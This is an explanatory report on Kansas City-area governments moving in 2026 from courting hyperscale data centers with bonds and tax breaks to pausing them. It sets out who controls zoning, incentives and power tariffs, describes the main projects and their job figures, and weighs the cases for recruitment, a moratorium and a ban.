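# Why Kansas City's leaders moved from recruiting data centers to slowing them in 2026

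## What changed in Kansas City and who decides on data centers there

During 2026, several public leaders in the Kansas City area, which straddles the Missouri-Kansas border, went from recruiting very large data centers with tax breaks to trying to slow them down. *KC leaders who courted data centers now want to slow them down* (Higginbotham, 2026) reported the reversal on the news site Axios on November 20. Port KC, a public agency in Kansas City, Missouri, that can issue bonds and grant tax breaks to developers, approved up to $10 billion in bonds for a Google campus in 2025 and now has no data center projects under consideration. Quinton Lucas, the mayor of Kansas City, Missouri, wants the city to pause all new large data centers. Cindy Holscher, the state senator elected governor of Kansas in November, regrets voting for the state's tax break for data centers and supports a temporary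 ban. The Kansas City council gave itself the final say over large data centers in January and rejected a 20-story one downtown in November. Over the summer, Jackson County, on the Missouri side, and its suburb Independence each began a 180-day pause on new applications.

Only the councils and the county legislature have changed any rules. Lucas and Holscher have stated positions, and Port KC has described its current workload, which does not rule out taking up a project next year. The two 180-day halts are moratoriums, which are temporary government halts on accepting or approving new applications. The City of Independence tells residents that its moratorium is not a ban and that the city may extend it.

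Lucas's move is fairly recent. Meta opened the city's first hyperscale data center in August 2025. About four months later, the television station KSHB asked Lucas whether residents could expect more of them, and he said they might well. His pause still appears to be only a proposal, as the council does not seem to have voted on it by early December 2026.

### What a hyperscale data center is

A data center is a facility full of computers that store, process and send data. The City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for a similar debate in North Carolina, covers data centers ranging from an IT closet in an office building to a stand-alone hyperscale site, which is a very large building or campus usually run by or for one big technology company.

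There is no agreed size at which a data center counts as large. In Arkansas, the City of Little Rock's *Mayor Scott Proposes Stronger Regulations on Data Centers* defines hyperscale data centers as sites of at least 250,000 square feet that use more than 50 megawatts. (One megawatt is enough for several hundred homes.) Independence set its threshold for "major" data centers at five megawatts, according to Tony's Kansas City's *Independence Passes Data Center Crackdown* (2026), a local blog post quoting the television station KCTV5. A restriction on "large" data centers in one city may therefore cover buildings that another city's rules would not.

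The servers run day and night, and nearly all the electricity they draw turns into heat. Cooling equipment removes that heat, often by evaporating water. A data center campus also needs land for server halls, electrical substations, backup generators and later phases. *Data Overload* (Boone, 2026), an article in the business magazine Ingram's, puts Golden Plains Technology Park, in Kansas City's northern districts, at 882 acres and 750 megawatts. At full size, it would draw about one and a half times the peak load of the Board of Public Utilities, which supplies power in Kansas City, Kansas, and peaks at around 500 megawatts.

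Artificial intelligence has increased data centers' demand for power because training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks or months, and answering users' requests afterwards takes more of them. These chips draw far more power than the processors in ordinary servers. Fifty planned data centers would raise Missouri's data center power demand from around 340 megawatts to more than 7,400, according to *Missouri's data center power demand is set to grow 20-fold* (Higginbotham and Sergent, 2026). The planned projects would average roughly 140 megawatts each, nearly three times Little Rock's threshold.

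Some of the planned capacity may never be built. Higginbotham reports that Evergy, the metro area's main electric company, still has more than 200 data center applications for power across the two states, but developers often look at several sites before choosing one. The load from existing data centers is already noticeable. Kansas City, Missouri, had about 30 data centers in January 2026, and the city's chief environmental officer told a council committee that month that they used six times as much energy as the municipal government, Smart Cities Dive reported.

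### Who controls what

A developer needs a contract for power and land where the rules allow a data center, and usually asks for tax relief as well. Different public bodies control each of these.

The city council controls land use within the limits of Kansas City, Missouri, but until 2026 it had little to decide about data centers. The city had no zoning rules specific to them, so developers could build them by right (without a special permit or a discretionary vote) in most parts of the city, according to the public radio station KCUR (2026). On January 15, 2026, the council passed Ordinance 251031, which added data centers to the zoning code with their own standards. The vote is recorded on tldrgov (2026), a website that summarizes council business.

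A city's planning commission usually votes on a project first, but the council makes the decision. The Kansas City commission opposed the downtown tower 6–0 in August (Flores, 2026, *Kansas City officials denied a plan for downtown data center*), and the council rejected it unanimously in November (Keegan, 2026, *Kansas City denies downtown data center*). In Edgerton, a small city on the Kansas side, the council overrode its commission's rejection.

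Developers can get property tax relief through Port KC or the city council. Port KC can issue revenue bonds and grant abatements, which reduce a project's property tax for a set number of years. A public body issues a revenue bond, but only the developer repays it, so the $10 billion figure for Google is not the size of the tax break. The council can also approve bond plans, so it can still offer a similar deal if Port KC stays out of the business. It unanimously approved a plan for Golden Plains with incentives that could reach $8.2 billion over 37 years, according to *KC Council sets stage for $8.2 billion in Golden Plains Tech Park* in Ingram's.

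The council has examined its own role in this, with little result so far. In January, three members sponsored a resolution, listed by tldrgov (2026), calling for the city manager to review the incentive policies and two chapters of the city code with data centers in mind. One of the three, Nathan Willett, later proposed a task force on data center transparency. In July, a committee postponed the proposal until August 11, according to a City Hall digest from the University of Missouri–Kansas City (UMKC, 2026).

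Jackson County's moratorium covers only unincorporated land, meaning land outside any city, so it does not apply in Independence or in the large part of Kansas City that lies within the county. GovTech's *County Near Kansas City Considers Data Center Zoning Change* described this limit when the measure was still a 120-day proposal. The final version lasts 180 days and also halts applications for battery storage sites (Kaut, 2026, *Jackson County Legislature approves 180-day moratorium*). County legislators have since begun work on permanent rules, with a public forum on October 1 (Gamboa, 2026, *Jackson County legislators push to establish new data center guardrails*).

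Independence holds an unusual number of these powers. Its council sets the zoning and approved the tax breaks for the campus of Nebius, a company that rents out computing power for AI. The city also owns its electric utility, Independence Power & Light. The council still has to vote on a lease for another proposed data center, from a company called Patmos. Ledonne (2026) reported in *Independence neighbors share data center frustration as city delays decision* that the council had postponed that vote from November 16 into December.

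The two state governments mostly control sales tax. Missouri has exempted data centers' equipment and electricity since 2015. The Kansas exemption took effect on July 1, 2025, and lasts 20 years. It covers both state and local tax, according to a notice from Sedgwick County (2026), which includes Wichita and adopted its own 90-day pause. The legislature in Topeka has therefore given up some revenue that would have gone to local governments. To qualify, a project must be worth more than $250 million, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Kansas City, Kansas, planning commission advances proposed $12.6B data center*. Holscher can propose ending the exemption once she takes office in January 2027, but the legislature would have to repeal it.

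The Kansas Corporation Commission and the Missouri Public Service Commission regulate Evergy separately and decide what it can charge for power. Each has approved a large-load tariff, which sets prices and contract terms for customers with very high power demand. Both tariffs require data centers to sign up for at least 12 years and to pay for at least 80% of the power they reserve. These terms apply only to Evergy's customers, so the city-owned utilities in Independence, Missouri, and Kansas City, Kansas, have to work out their own.

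The effect of a refusal therefore depends on who gives it. When a council denies zoning approval, the developer cannot build on that site. When Port KC declines to issue bonds, the developer loses one route to a tax break but may still build. In June, the developer of an AI data center planned for the Northland, the part of Kansas City north of the Missouri River, withdrew its bond application (Ledonne, 2026, *Northland AI data center withdraws bond application with Port KC*). The withdrawal ended the request for public help but did not by itself rule out construction.

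### Why one pause does not bind the neighbors

The metro area covers 16 counties in two states. No city or county can suspend another's zoning, and no regional body has authority over them. Boone argued in April, before either Missouri pause passed, that a halt in Jackson County would move projects elsewhere in the region without much changing their number, because Wyandotte, Platte, Clay and Johnson counties remained open to them. Golden Plains is in Clay and Platte counties, so a Jackson County moratorium would not have applied to it.

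Events in Kansas support at least the legal half of this. In July, with both Missouri pauses in force, Edgerton approved an $860 million data center (KCUR, *Edgerton approves data center over planning commission’s rejection and residents’ objections*, 2026). In September, De Soto's planning commission backed a second hyperscale project while residents petitioned for a ban (Ledonne, *Second hyper-scale data center moves forward in De Soto*, 2026). It is unclear whether the pauses pushed any project across the border. Edgerton is poor evidence that they did, because protesters were already bringing signs to its city hall in May, weeks before Jackson County acted.

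Kansas and Missouri each have a state government that could act on data centers across its whole side of the border, which no local government can do. So far, both states have used that power to exempt data centers from tax. Josh Hawley, a US senator from Missouri, has called for a nationwide moratorium, which Congress would have to pass.

### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 2021 | Kansas City council approves the Golden Plains bond plan | Ingram's |
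| July 1, 2025 | Kansas sales tax exemption takes effect | Sedgwick County |
| July 2025 | Port KC approves up to $10 billion in bonds for Google | Higginbotham |
| August 2025 | Meta opens the first phase of its Kansas City campus | KCUR |
| January 15, 2026 | Kansas City council passes its first data center zoning rules | tldrgov |
| April 2026 | Independence voters unseat two council members who backed Nebius | Boone |
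| June 22, 2026 | Jackson County adopts a 180-day moratorium | Kaut |
| July 6, 2026 | Independence adopts a 180-day moratorium | City of Independence |
| July 2026 | Edgerton, Kansas, approves an $860 million data center | KCUR |
| Early October 2026 | Independence requires council approval above five megawatts | Tony's Kansas City |
| November 12, 2026 | Kansas City council rejects the downtown tower | Keegan |
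| December 2026 | Independence vote on the Patmos lease due | Ledonne |

Jackson County's 180 days, counted from passage, run out around December 19. The same count for Independence ends at the start of January 2027.

### The three positions

Evergy and the construction unions want data center construction to continue on better terms. Chuck Caisley, the utility's chief customer officer, wants communities to ask developers for benefits such as school funding. The building trades council opposes any moratorium.

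Lucas, Holscher and the Jackson County Legislature want a limited pause on data centers while governments study the effects and write rules. In a statement quoted in *Amid Outrage* (Tony's Kansas City, 2026), Manny Abarca, the legislature's chairman, presented the county's pause as no threat to progress.

KC Data Center Watchdog, an activist group about a year old, wants Kansas City to ban new data centers outright. *Kansas City Data Center Ban Coming Soon???* (Tony's Kansas City, 2026) excerpts a Kansas City Star column that says around 50 people came to the group's meeting at a Westport church on November 15. If the city doesn't pass a ban, the activists plan to seek a public vote on one.

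## The case for recruiting data centers

The case for recruiting data centers starts with how little tax the land produced. When the Kansas City council approved Golden Plains Technology Park, the site was farmland yielding about $20,000 a year in property tax, according to KCUR's *A Massive Northland Data Center Could Help Kansas City*. Its backers forecast $1.8 billion over the plan's 37 years in payments in lieu of taxes (PILOTs), which a developer agrees to pay schools and local governments in place of the abated tax. For Project Kestrel, a campus planned near the airport, Port KC forecast more than $110 million in new revenue over the bond term from a site that was paying $1,400 a year, according to The Platte County Landmark's *$100 billion data center campus coming to area* (2025). Both comparisons use the tax from nearly empty land as the baseline and don't include what the same data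 center would owe without an abatement.

Recruiters also stress that private companies finance the projects. Jon Stephens, Port KC's chief executive, said in Axios' *Kansas City's largest data center project gets $100B green light* that Kestrel's developer must repay everything it borrows within 35 years and that no public money is at risk. Port KC expected the roads, water lines and fiber built for the campus to open neighboring land to other uses.

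Supporters also hoped data centers would give Kansas City a place in a growing industry. Before the Golden Plains vote, the developer Brad Hardin told a council committee that Kansas City had fallen behind smaller cities such as Des Moines and Omaha in attracting data centers. He thought the park might also help keep young people from leaving for technology jobs on the coasts. Mayor Lucas was still making a similar argument in October 2025, when the AI computing company Lambda announced a data center in an empty Northland building. "We are building the infrastructure to capitalize on AI's boom," he said in the Missouri Department of Economic Development's *Lambda to establish AI factory facility in Kansas City*. The Lambda project dropped its request for Port KC bonds the following June, Ledonne reported.

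The evidence for this last argument is thin. Economic experts told KSHB that large technology companies were coming to the Midwest for cheap land, cheap utilities and incentives. None of these requires a local software industry or does much to create one, since a data center's users can be anywhere. *Kansas City wins big with new hyperscale data center* (Phillips, 2022) quotes Meta praising the region's pool of talent when it chose Kansas City, but Meta was referring to talent for construction and operations.

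### The main projects

Four of the six main developments are in the Northland. The other two are in Liberty, a Missouri suburb in Clay County, and De Soto, a small city in Johnson County, Kansas.

Meta's Golden Plains data center has been running since August 2025. It is at the northwest corner of Interstate 435 and US Highway 169, in a park developed by Hardin's company, Diode Ventures. Phillips put the original plan at $800 million and nearly one million square feet, but by the opening Meta was describing an investment of more than $1 billion. The whole park could hold 5.5 million square feet, so Meta's original plan would fill less than a fifth of it. KCUR gave the park's size as 767 acres when the council approved it. Ingram's later gave it as 882 acres, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

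Google's first Missouri campus is in the Hunt Midwest Business Center, east of the Worlds of Fun amusement park. Google announced it in March 2024 as a $1 billion investment. *Google Kansas City East*, by the research organization Epoch AI, follows the construction through satellite images. In April 2026, the first of four buildings lacked only a few cooling fans, the second's cooling towers were about half installed, the third was getting its roof, and the fourth was still a cleared foundation. Based on the pace of construction, Epoch AI projected that the first building would start operating around August 2026, with 105 megawatts for its computers.

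Project Mica, Google's second campus, covers about 500 acres at the northeast corner of the same interchange as Golden Plains. Google bought the land from Diode Ventures, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google buys 500 acres in Kansas City's Northland*. The plan has five buildings, totaling 1.56 million square feet by Baxtel's count. Port KC approved the bonds in July 2025, when Google's role was still a rumor. Keegan reports in *Google announces construction underway for second data center campus in Kansas City* that Google confirmed its role in February 2026, with construction already under way. The company would not give a completion date, but said its data centers usually take 18 to 24 months.

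Stephens said in Axios' *Port KC approves $10B data hub funding* that $1 billion of Mica's $10 billion would go toward construction and the other $9 billion toward internal systems and continuing upgrades. Most of the investment would therefore pay for equipment, much of it probably made outside the region, and some of it would replace older equipment. The figures for the Hunt Midwest campus vary widely. Google announced $1 billion, Epoch AI estimates a capital cost of $4 billion for the first building's computing capacity, and Port KC approved up to $25 billion in bonds over 35 years.

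Project Kestrel would be the largest of these projects, and it is the least certain. It would put six buildings, totaling up to 1.8 million square feet, on 379 acres just north of Kansas City International Airport. Hunt Midwest owned the land, and the developer is Shenandoah Computing LLC. Port KC's board approved up to $100 billion in bonds in August 2025 for construction over 20 years, according to Ingram's (2025). At the time, Port KC described the company behind the project only as one of the world's leading technology companies.

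That company is very probably Google. Data Center Map, an industry directory, lists Shenandoah as a Google affiliate that bought 430 acres for the campus in March 2026. Baxtel also links Google with Kestrel. Google does not appear to have confirmed its involvement, but it also kept its name off Mica for months.

Kestrel is moving forward, although construction does not seem to have started by early December 2026. Port KC had scheduled the first phase to begin that year. The developer has bought the land, which is a stronger sign of intent than the bond approval because the approval cost it little. Port KC is now reluctant to consider new data centers, but that does not by itself undo its 2025 vote. Still, the $100 billion is the most that can be issued in bonds for several phases over two decades, and the developer could build only some of them.

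Metrobloks, a Los Angeles developer, plans a $1.4 billion data center in Liberty, with three buildings totaling 568,800 square feet. It formed a joint venture with Lincoln Property Company, and the partners bought a site of roughly 30 acres, according to CommercialSearch's *Metrobloks, Lincoln Property Form Data Center JV*. The site already had zoning and power for a data center. The 150-megawatt facility would be large but would use a small fraction of Mica's land. It is unclear whether construction has begun.

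The California developer Beale Infrastructure began building a $3 billion campus in De Soto in April 2026, on 300 acres west of the Panasonic battery plant. The design has grown from 1.14 million square feet to nearly 2.9 million, still in four buildings, according to Johnson County Post's *De Soto’s approved data center project doubles in size from initial designs* (2026). Beale expects to finish the first two buildings in 2028 and has given no date for the others. The Texas company Digital Realty wants to build nearby on 1,400 acres, nearly three times the area of Mica. It had submitted a site plan by late July (Schoenig, 2026, *De Soto reviewing site application*) and won the planning commission's support in September.

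### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Data centers employ many people during construction and few afterwards. The recruiters' own figures show this, so the dispute is mostly about how much weight to give the small number of permanent jobs. Meta (2025) and Beale Infrastructure published job figures for their own campuses, and the Missouri Department of Economic Development's *Metrobloks announces plans for $1.4 billion data center in Liberty* gives figures for Liberty. The construction figure for Mica, from Axios' *Google confirms $10B Project Mica in KC*, is the number of workers Google's projects typically need.

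| Project | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Plains, whole park | Thousands over about 11 years | About 360 | KCUR |
| Meta at Golden Plains | Average of 1,500 on site at peak | More than 100 | Meta |
| Google's Project Mica | About 1,200 at peak | Not announced | Axios |
| Project Kestrel | Not announced | About 50 per phase | The Platte County Landmark |
| Metrobloks in Liberty | Hundreds | At least 30 | Missouri Department of Economic Development |
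| Beale in De Soto, first phase | Hundreds | 50 | Beale Infrastructure |

Google's Hunt Midwest campus is missing from the table because the state announced only a combined figure for temporary and permanent jobs. The Missouri Governor's Office promised "up to 1,300 jobs" in *Governor Parson Announces Google's Selection of Kansas City for New Data Center* (2024). Most of these were probably construction jobs, since Google's projects typically need about 1,200 construction workers at their peak.

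Meta's data center is the only project far enough along to compare with its forecast. In 2022 its supporters expected more than 1,300 workers at the peak of construction and 100 permanent jobs. Local economic development officials quoted in Startland News' *Meta’s billion-dollar KC data center just came online* (2025) said that about 1,500 tradespeople were on site on average when construction was busiest. When the center opened, Meta said it would support more than 100 jobs once fully operational, so the permanent figure was still an expectation. Nothing here suggests the recruiters inflated their numbers, since they promised few permanent jobs and the center appears to be on track to provide about that many.

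The jobs pay well. Metrobloks' 30 jobs would average $95,649 a year, and Port KC expects Kestrel's to average more than $100,000. But Liberty's campus represents about $47 million of investment per permanent job, so it is hard to justify a data center as an employment program.

Recruiters have tried to raise the job count by including more kinds of work. Stephens told Port KC's commissioners that each Kestrel building could employ more than 200 people, far above Port KC's estimate of about 50 per phase. His total included contracted security and trade workers, who may account for much of the difference. A contracted security guard is unlikely to earn the six-figure average salary that Port KC advertised for the 50 jobs in its estimate.

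Google claims that each direct job at its data centers generates nearly nine more locally, according to *Missouri Secures $15 Billion Investment from Google in Montgomery County*, the Missouri Governor's Office's announcement about a campus in another part of the state. The nine include maintenance, landscaping and specialized construction, though the construction jobs mostly end when the building is finished. The announcement doesn't explain how the estimate was made. Even if it is accurate, 50 permanent jobs would become about 500 in total, in a metro area with more than a million jobs.

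Construction jobs are a stronger argument for data centers. Each site needs its full crew for only part of the construction period, but electricians and pipefitters can move from a finished campus to the next one. Construction on Meta's site began in 2022, Google broke ground at Hunt Midwest in 2024, and Mica was under way by early 2026. Beale's first phase in De Soto should last into 2028, and Kestrel could add work for two decades. A worker could spend much of a career building data centers in the region if companies keep starting new ones. Because workers can move between sites, adding up every project's peak workforce would count some people several times.

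### Why some school districts supported projects

A data center can bring a school district money without adding many students. The state expected the Liberty campus to place "limited demands on schools, emergency services, and municipal resources." A housing development on the same land would also pay property tax, but the district would have to teach the children who moved in.

The superintendents of the Smithville, North Kansas City and Platte County R-3 districts strongly endorsed the Golden Plains project, according to the developers' attorneys, who had an obvious interest in saying so. By the attorneys' account, the districts were sharing in about $20,000 a year from the farmland, so even a heavily abated data center would pay them more.

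De Soto is a larger and more recent example. Beale's PILOT there depends on square footage, so the bigger design raised the payments. A company spokesperson told the Johnson County Post that the city would now receive $163 million and the local school district $78 million, and that sales tax on power and franchise fees would add another $250 million. The spokesperson did not break these totals down by year. In June 2026, Mayor Rick Walker still saw the revenue as a chance to grow the city, he told Fox and Ruiz (2026) in *De Soto mayor welcomes data center growth*. But the larger design also lost Beale the trust of some residents, who saw it as a breach of what the company had originally shown them.

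### What the companies paid for workforce programs

Developers have also offered money for training, separately from PILOTs. For Mica, Google paid $1.75 million upfront, with $1.5 million going to the Smithville School District for workforce development and $250,000 to the Northland Career Center, which teaches trades such as welding and health care. The payments did not depend on construction progress, so the recipients would keep the money even if Google built slowly. They equal less than 0.2% of the $1 billion that Stephens expected to go toward construction alone.

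Kestrel's developer agreed to more. The Northland Career Center would receive $2.62 million over the first five years, and a charge of 25 cents per square foot would raise an estimated $15.75 million for training in the area. The charge appears to be annual, because 25 cents on 1.8 million square feet is $450,000, which would take 35 years to add up to $15.75 million. Raising the full sum depends on the developer completing all six buildings and paying the charge on each for 35 years. If it stopped after two buildings of average size, the charge would raise about a third as much.

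Google's earlier commitments at Hunt Midwest included $100,000 for the North Kansas City School District's science and arts center. The company also brought the area its Skilled Trades and Readiness program, which teaches entry-level construction skills. Nearly 130 Missourians had graduated by the time of the Montgomery County announcement, and most were working in construction or a related trade. The program is one of the few workforce benefits with a reported result, though it is unknown how many graduates would have found such work anyway. Google has since announced a $20 million fund to lower household energy bills in several Missouri counties, including Clay and Platte.

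Scott Fricker, the presiding commissioner of Platte County, objected to the choice of recipients. He asked why the deal set aside about $16 million for workforce development and offered nothing similar to the county's mental health board, library or ambulance districts, in a statement on Kestrel quoted in The Platte County Citizen's *Commissioner opposes development*. These bodies depend on local taxes too. Training money also benefits the data center developers who pay it, because they need the electricians and technicians that the programs produce. Students can still benefit from the training, but it is a cheaper concession for a developer than unrestricted money.

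### The case against a pause in late 2026

Port KC argues for recruiting data centers less enthusiastically than it used to. Stephens told Higginbotham that the agency supports "a measured approach" and that public opinion is very important. Evergy and the construction unions now make much of the case, mainly by arguing against moratoriums.

Chuck Caisley of Evergy says temporary bans "aren't the best tool" and would rather see communities bargain for benefits. Evergy gains when data centers connect because it sells them power, but his proposal is still worth considering. A council that can refuse a project can set conditions for approving it, while a moratorium brings neither the project nor the benefits. Bargaining became more practical in Kansas City, Missouri, in January, when the council gained the final say over large data centers.

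Past deals give mixed support for bargaining. De Soto secured payments that grow with the buildings, while Mica's workforce money was a small fixed sum. A developer can also leave. Beale withdrew its proposal for a second Johnson County data center, in Gardner, after the city told it to expect no incentives, according to KSHB's *Beale Infrastructure withdraws application for Gardner data center*. For recruiters, this is evidence that tax breaks decide where data centers go. It also shows a limit to Caisley's approach, because a developer may expect the community to give up tax revenue before offering anything in return. Beale could more easily walk away from Gardner because it already had an approved project in De Soto.

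Ralph Oropeza, the building trades council's business manager, told Higginbotham that the council objects to pauses because they reduce apprenticeships. Apprentices learn a trade over several years, largely through paid work on building sites, and contractors take on fewer of them when they expect less work. A pause could therefore reduce the number of apprentices before any site closed. Data centers are also connected to training in eastern Missouri, where Google is supporting a center that aims to train more than 2,300 construction laborers over two years, 1,500 of them apprentices.

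Oropeza did not quantify the losses in the statement to Higginbotham. The Jackson County and Independence moratoriums exempt projects that already have approval, and neither covers Mica or Hunt Midwest, so crews there can keep working. Any loss would come later, if a pause left a gap between the campuses now under construction and the next ones. A six-month pause might make little difference to that schedule, but repeated extensions or a ban would affect it much more.

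Critics reply that the public is subsidizing the wrong kind of work. Morgan Said cast the Port KC board's only vote against Kestrel, saying data centers "create a minimal number of permanent jobs." She wanted incentives to go to job creation and housing construction instead. Building housing also takes electricians, plumbers and apprentices, so her alternative would not necessarily leave the building trades without work. But it would take a great deal of housing to employ as many of them at once as Meta did on a single site.

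## The cases for a pause and for a ban

Supporters of a pause generally expect the Kansas City area to build more data centers eventually. They complain that projects have arrived faster than the rules for them, and they want to write the rules first. Supporters of a ban doubt that any rules would be good enough.

### How Mayor Lucas came to want a pause

Lucas's position changed over about eleven months. By December 2025, hundreds of people had spent several weeks asking him to delay data centers, according to Ledonne's *KCMO neighbors push back against more data center development*. Ledonne told him that the Northland already had four hyperscale data centers (some must have been unfinished, since only Meta's was running) and asked whether to expect more. He replied, "I think it's fair to say the answer may be yes." He probably said this on or around December 9, the date that SpeakEasy KCMO,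 the city's public engagement website, lists for the council committee hearing her report covers.

Lucas already had some concerns, telling Ledonne that residents were paying high utility bills and that the city needed a broader conversation about energy rates. But he treated this as something to work out while construction continued, and at the time he wanted the zoning ordinance that the council passed in January.

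By August 2026 he was opposing an individual project. After the planning commission voted against the downtown tower, he wrote on social media that the council was unlikely to reverse the decision and that he would not support a reversal, Flores reported. Developers could tell little from this about how he would treat other sites, because a 20-story data center replacing a historic building raised problems that a campus on Northland farmland would not.

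His November statement to Higginbotham went much further. He wants the city to pause all new large data centers so that it can do "a good deal more research and community engagement." He does not appear to have said publicly how long the pause should last or how big a data center must be to count as large. Kansas City's zoning code has a dividing line at 500,000 square feet, according to KCUR's *Kansas City just changed its zoning to make data centers harder* (2026). If a pause applied that line to each building separately, it could miss a campus like Google's Project Mica, whose five buildings average about 312,000 square feet.

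### What Port KC has committed to

Port KC has not committed to a pause. Jon Stephens told Higginbotham that the agency isn't "currently considering any data center projects." But nothing suggests that its board has adopted a rule against them, so the agency could take up a new application in January without reversing any decision. KCUR reported that the agency would not need public approval to grant another tax break.

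Stephens attributes the lack of projects to the agency's approach, but the Lambda project's withdrawal in June also contributed. Port KC's response to the next developer that asks for bonds will show more clearly how cautious it has become.

### Writing rules before the next application

Sean Smith, vice chair of the Jackson County Legislature, made the most developed argument for a pause when he proposed one in April. A pause "gives us time to just be thoughtful when we don't have an application pending," he said, as quoted by Boone.

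Smith's timing makes sense. Once a developer has applied, it has usually spent money on land and design, and any new rule looks like an attempt to help or block that project. Strict rules also look expensive when officials could lose a specific investment. With no application pending, legislators can decide how far a data center should be from houses without also deciding whether to lose a billion-dollar project. Smith thinks developers would benefit too, because they would know what the county accepts before they apply. Abarca, the chairman, also saw no conflict between the pause and progress.

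Boone writes that the Nebius campus in Independence became a case study for county legislators in what happens when a project moves faster than policy. Residents there fought over the tax breaks through petitions and a lawsuit when the city already had a specific deal to defend.

The county's notification rule is an example of a problem a pause could fix. It requires notice to people living within 1,000 feet of a proposed project. At a county hearing this spring, one speaker said that would mean telling only four people, according to notes published by The Beacon, a local news outlet that pays residents to document public meetings. Smith agreed that the rule needed review. The rule would be much harder to change after a developer had notified those four people and started the approval process.

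Opponents of the pause said at the same hearing that concerns about water and energy were overstated, partly because the technology was improving so quickly. If it is improving that quickly, the county has some reason to wait, because a data center approved later would probably use more efficient equipment.

A few months is also short compared with deals like those for Golden Plains and Kestrel, which run for decades, so even a modest improvement in the terms could be worth the delay. The risk is that a developer leaves and doesn't return. Boone warns that companies cannot easily reverse large infrastructure decisions once they have made them elsewhere. The Beacon's notes suggest that Smith had this risk in mind when he proposed 120 days, and that he wanted enough time to hear from experts, set regulations and understand the county's liabilities without missing opportunities. The legislature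 eventually chose 180 days.

Smith's argument fits unincorporated Jackson County better than Independence, where the council has been considering the Patmos lease during its own moratorium. It also depends on the county using the time well. Gamboa reported that Smith and another legislator, Venessa Huskey, held their public forum on the new rules on October 1. That was 101 days into the pause, with about eleven weeks left to turn residents' comments into an ordinance.

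The WEALTH Coalition (2026), which is campaigning for a moratorium in Kansas, wants a halt until governments adopt what it calls guardrails. These include public hearings before approval, a permit process that considers each project separately, and buffer zones around schools, hospitals, nursing facilities and homes. The coalition also wants large data centers to bring their own new clean power. This pause could not expire before the rules were ready, but it would never end if a government never agreed on them. Boone expects developers to be much more wary of an open-ended halt than of one with a clear end date.

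### The two studies Kansas City proposed

Kansas City had ordered research on data centers almost ten months before Lucas called for more of it. On January 29, 2026, the council adopted Resolution 260075, according to tldrgov. It directs City Manager Mario Vasquez to evaluate how data centers affect the environment, local economic growth and what consumers pay for water and electricity. Its sponsors were Mayor Pro Tem Ryana Parks-Shaw, Melissa Patterson Hazley and Nathan Willett.

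The study was meant to cover questions the new zoning ordinance left open. SpeakEasy KCMO's *KC Development Code Refresh* explains that under the ordinance, a developer must show that utilities have enough capacity for its project. Evergy can confirm in a letter that there is enough power without saying who will pay for new equipment or how much pollution the power plants will produce. Council member Eric Bunch told KCUR when the ordinance passed that the council still wanted more detail on environmental impact. Jensen Adams, the city's chief environmental officer, had told a committee that month that the effect on Kansas City's 2022 climate plan would depend partly on how quickly the grid got cleaner and whether data centers helped with that, Smart Cities Dive reported.

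The city does not appear to have published any findings from the study by early December 2026, and staff may still be working on it. Lucas's request for much more research suggests that any work they have done so far hasn't settled the questions.

Willett's proposed Data Center Transparency Task Force, in Ordinance 260638, was broader. He had complained to a council committee in December that a Wendy's in his area got more public engagement than a billion-dollar data center. The task force would recommend ways to regulate data centers, make them more transparent and protect utility customers. It would also look at community benefits, workforce development and possible city revenue, according to the ordinance's title, which UMKC reproduces.

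The ordinance seems to have stalled after the committee postponed it in July without a presentation or testimony. There is no sign that the council has passed it since or that a task force is at work.

Neither study came with a halt on applications, so developers could have kept proposing data centers while the city did its research. Other governments have combined the two. New Orleans stopped new data centers on January 28 while its planning commission reviewed the zoning, Smart Cities Dive reported. At the July meeting where the task force was postponed, Kansas City's committee also endorsed a halt, but on sales of city-owned property in the 18th and Vine District, the city's historic jazz neighborhood. The halt would last up to 14 months while staff wrote a redevelopment plan, which would be due at the end of that period. A data center pause would be a bigger step because it would restrict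 private landowners, but the council could set a deadline for the research in the same way.

### KC Data Center Watchdog and the case for a ban

KC Data Center Watchdog formed in late 2025. It draws on the climate group Sunrise KC, the tenants' union KC Tenants and the labor group Missouri Workers Power, according to a Kansas City Star column by David Hudnall that Tony's Kansas City excerpted. The groups overlap. Brooke Bowlin, for example, spoke for Watchdog in January and for Sunrise in August.

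Tony's Kansas City mocks the campaign as the work of about two dozen young activists. Opposition to data centers is clearly wider than that, since council members had received thousands of emails and calls by December 2025. But some of those probably came through organized letter campaigns, and residents who asked for stricter permits did not necessarily want a ban.

The activists object to the data centers and to how public bodies approve them. Sunrise Movement Kansas City's *Tell City Council to require special use permits for all data centers* argues that data centers pollute, keep the region dependent on fossil fuels and raise energy rates, and that tax abatements take money from schools and other services. Katie Currid, a Watchdog organizer, told KCUR that residents should be able to find out whether a new substation or power plant built for one development raised their power bills.

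Watchdog campaigned against the Nebius project with a local group called Stop the AI Data Center in Independence. Their letter to the council, Sunrise Movement Kansas City's *Tell Independence City Council to Vote No on Chapter 100*, said the campus would use eight times as much energy a year as all of Independence. It put water use at up to 3,200 gallons a day, only about as much as ten households use, so power was a much more serious objection than water at that site. The campaign focused on the tax breaks because a Nebius representative had said the project was unlikely to proceed without them, but the council approved them.

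In Kansas City, the activists first asked for less than a ban. In January they wanted the council to require a special use permit for every data center. Such permits give case-by-case permission for uses the zoning code does not allow automatically. The council gave data centers their own zoning category, as Bowlin had requested, but still allowed them in manufacturing districts. Bowlin called the ordinance "just the first step" and told KCUR that the group was fighting to end data center development in the area, so the later demand for a ban changed the group's tactics more than its goal.

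This history helps explain why the activists rejected Willett's task force, even though it would have studied many of the problems they had raised. The task force would have had 13 members and lasted two years, according to a statement quoted in *Activists Oppose Task Force & Demand Kansas City Data Center Ban* (Tony's Kansas City, 2026). The activists objected that voters could not control its appointed members, and that the ordinance defined the required fields of expertise, such as energy development, too loosely. They expected the task force to delay real protections and give the council an excuse to say it had acted.

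The complaint about delay is convincing, because two years of study without a halt would give developers two years to apply. The complaint about experts is weaker, because working out who pays for a substation takes technical knowledge, and a task force without it would have to rely on Evergy and the developers. Still, the activists had reason to ask who would choose the experts, since many people who know energy development well have worked for the companies involved.

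Bowlin's best argument for a ban is that developers will keep proposing data centers until the city bans them. Under case-by-case approval, residents have to organize against each project. Flores reported that 55 people spoke against the downtown tower at the planning commission and opponents sent 475 letters. A campus on farmland with four people living nearby would be unlikely to draw as much opposition, even if it used far more power. A ban would protect the city without residents having to turn up each time. It would also take the decision away from officials the activists no longer trust to bargain well.

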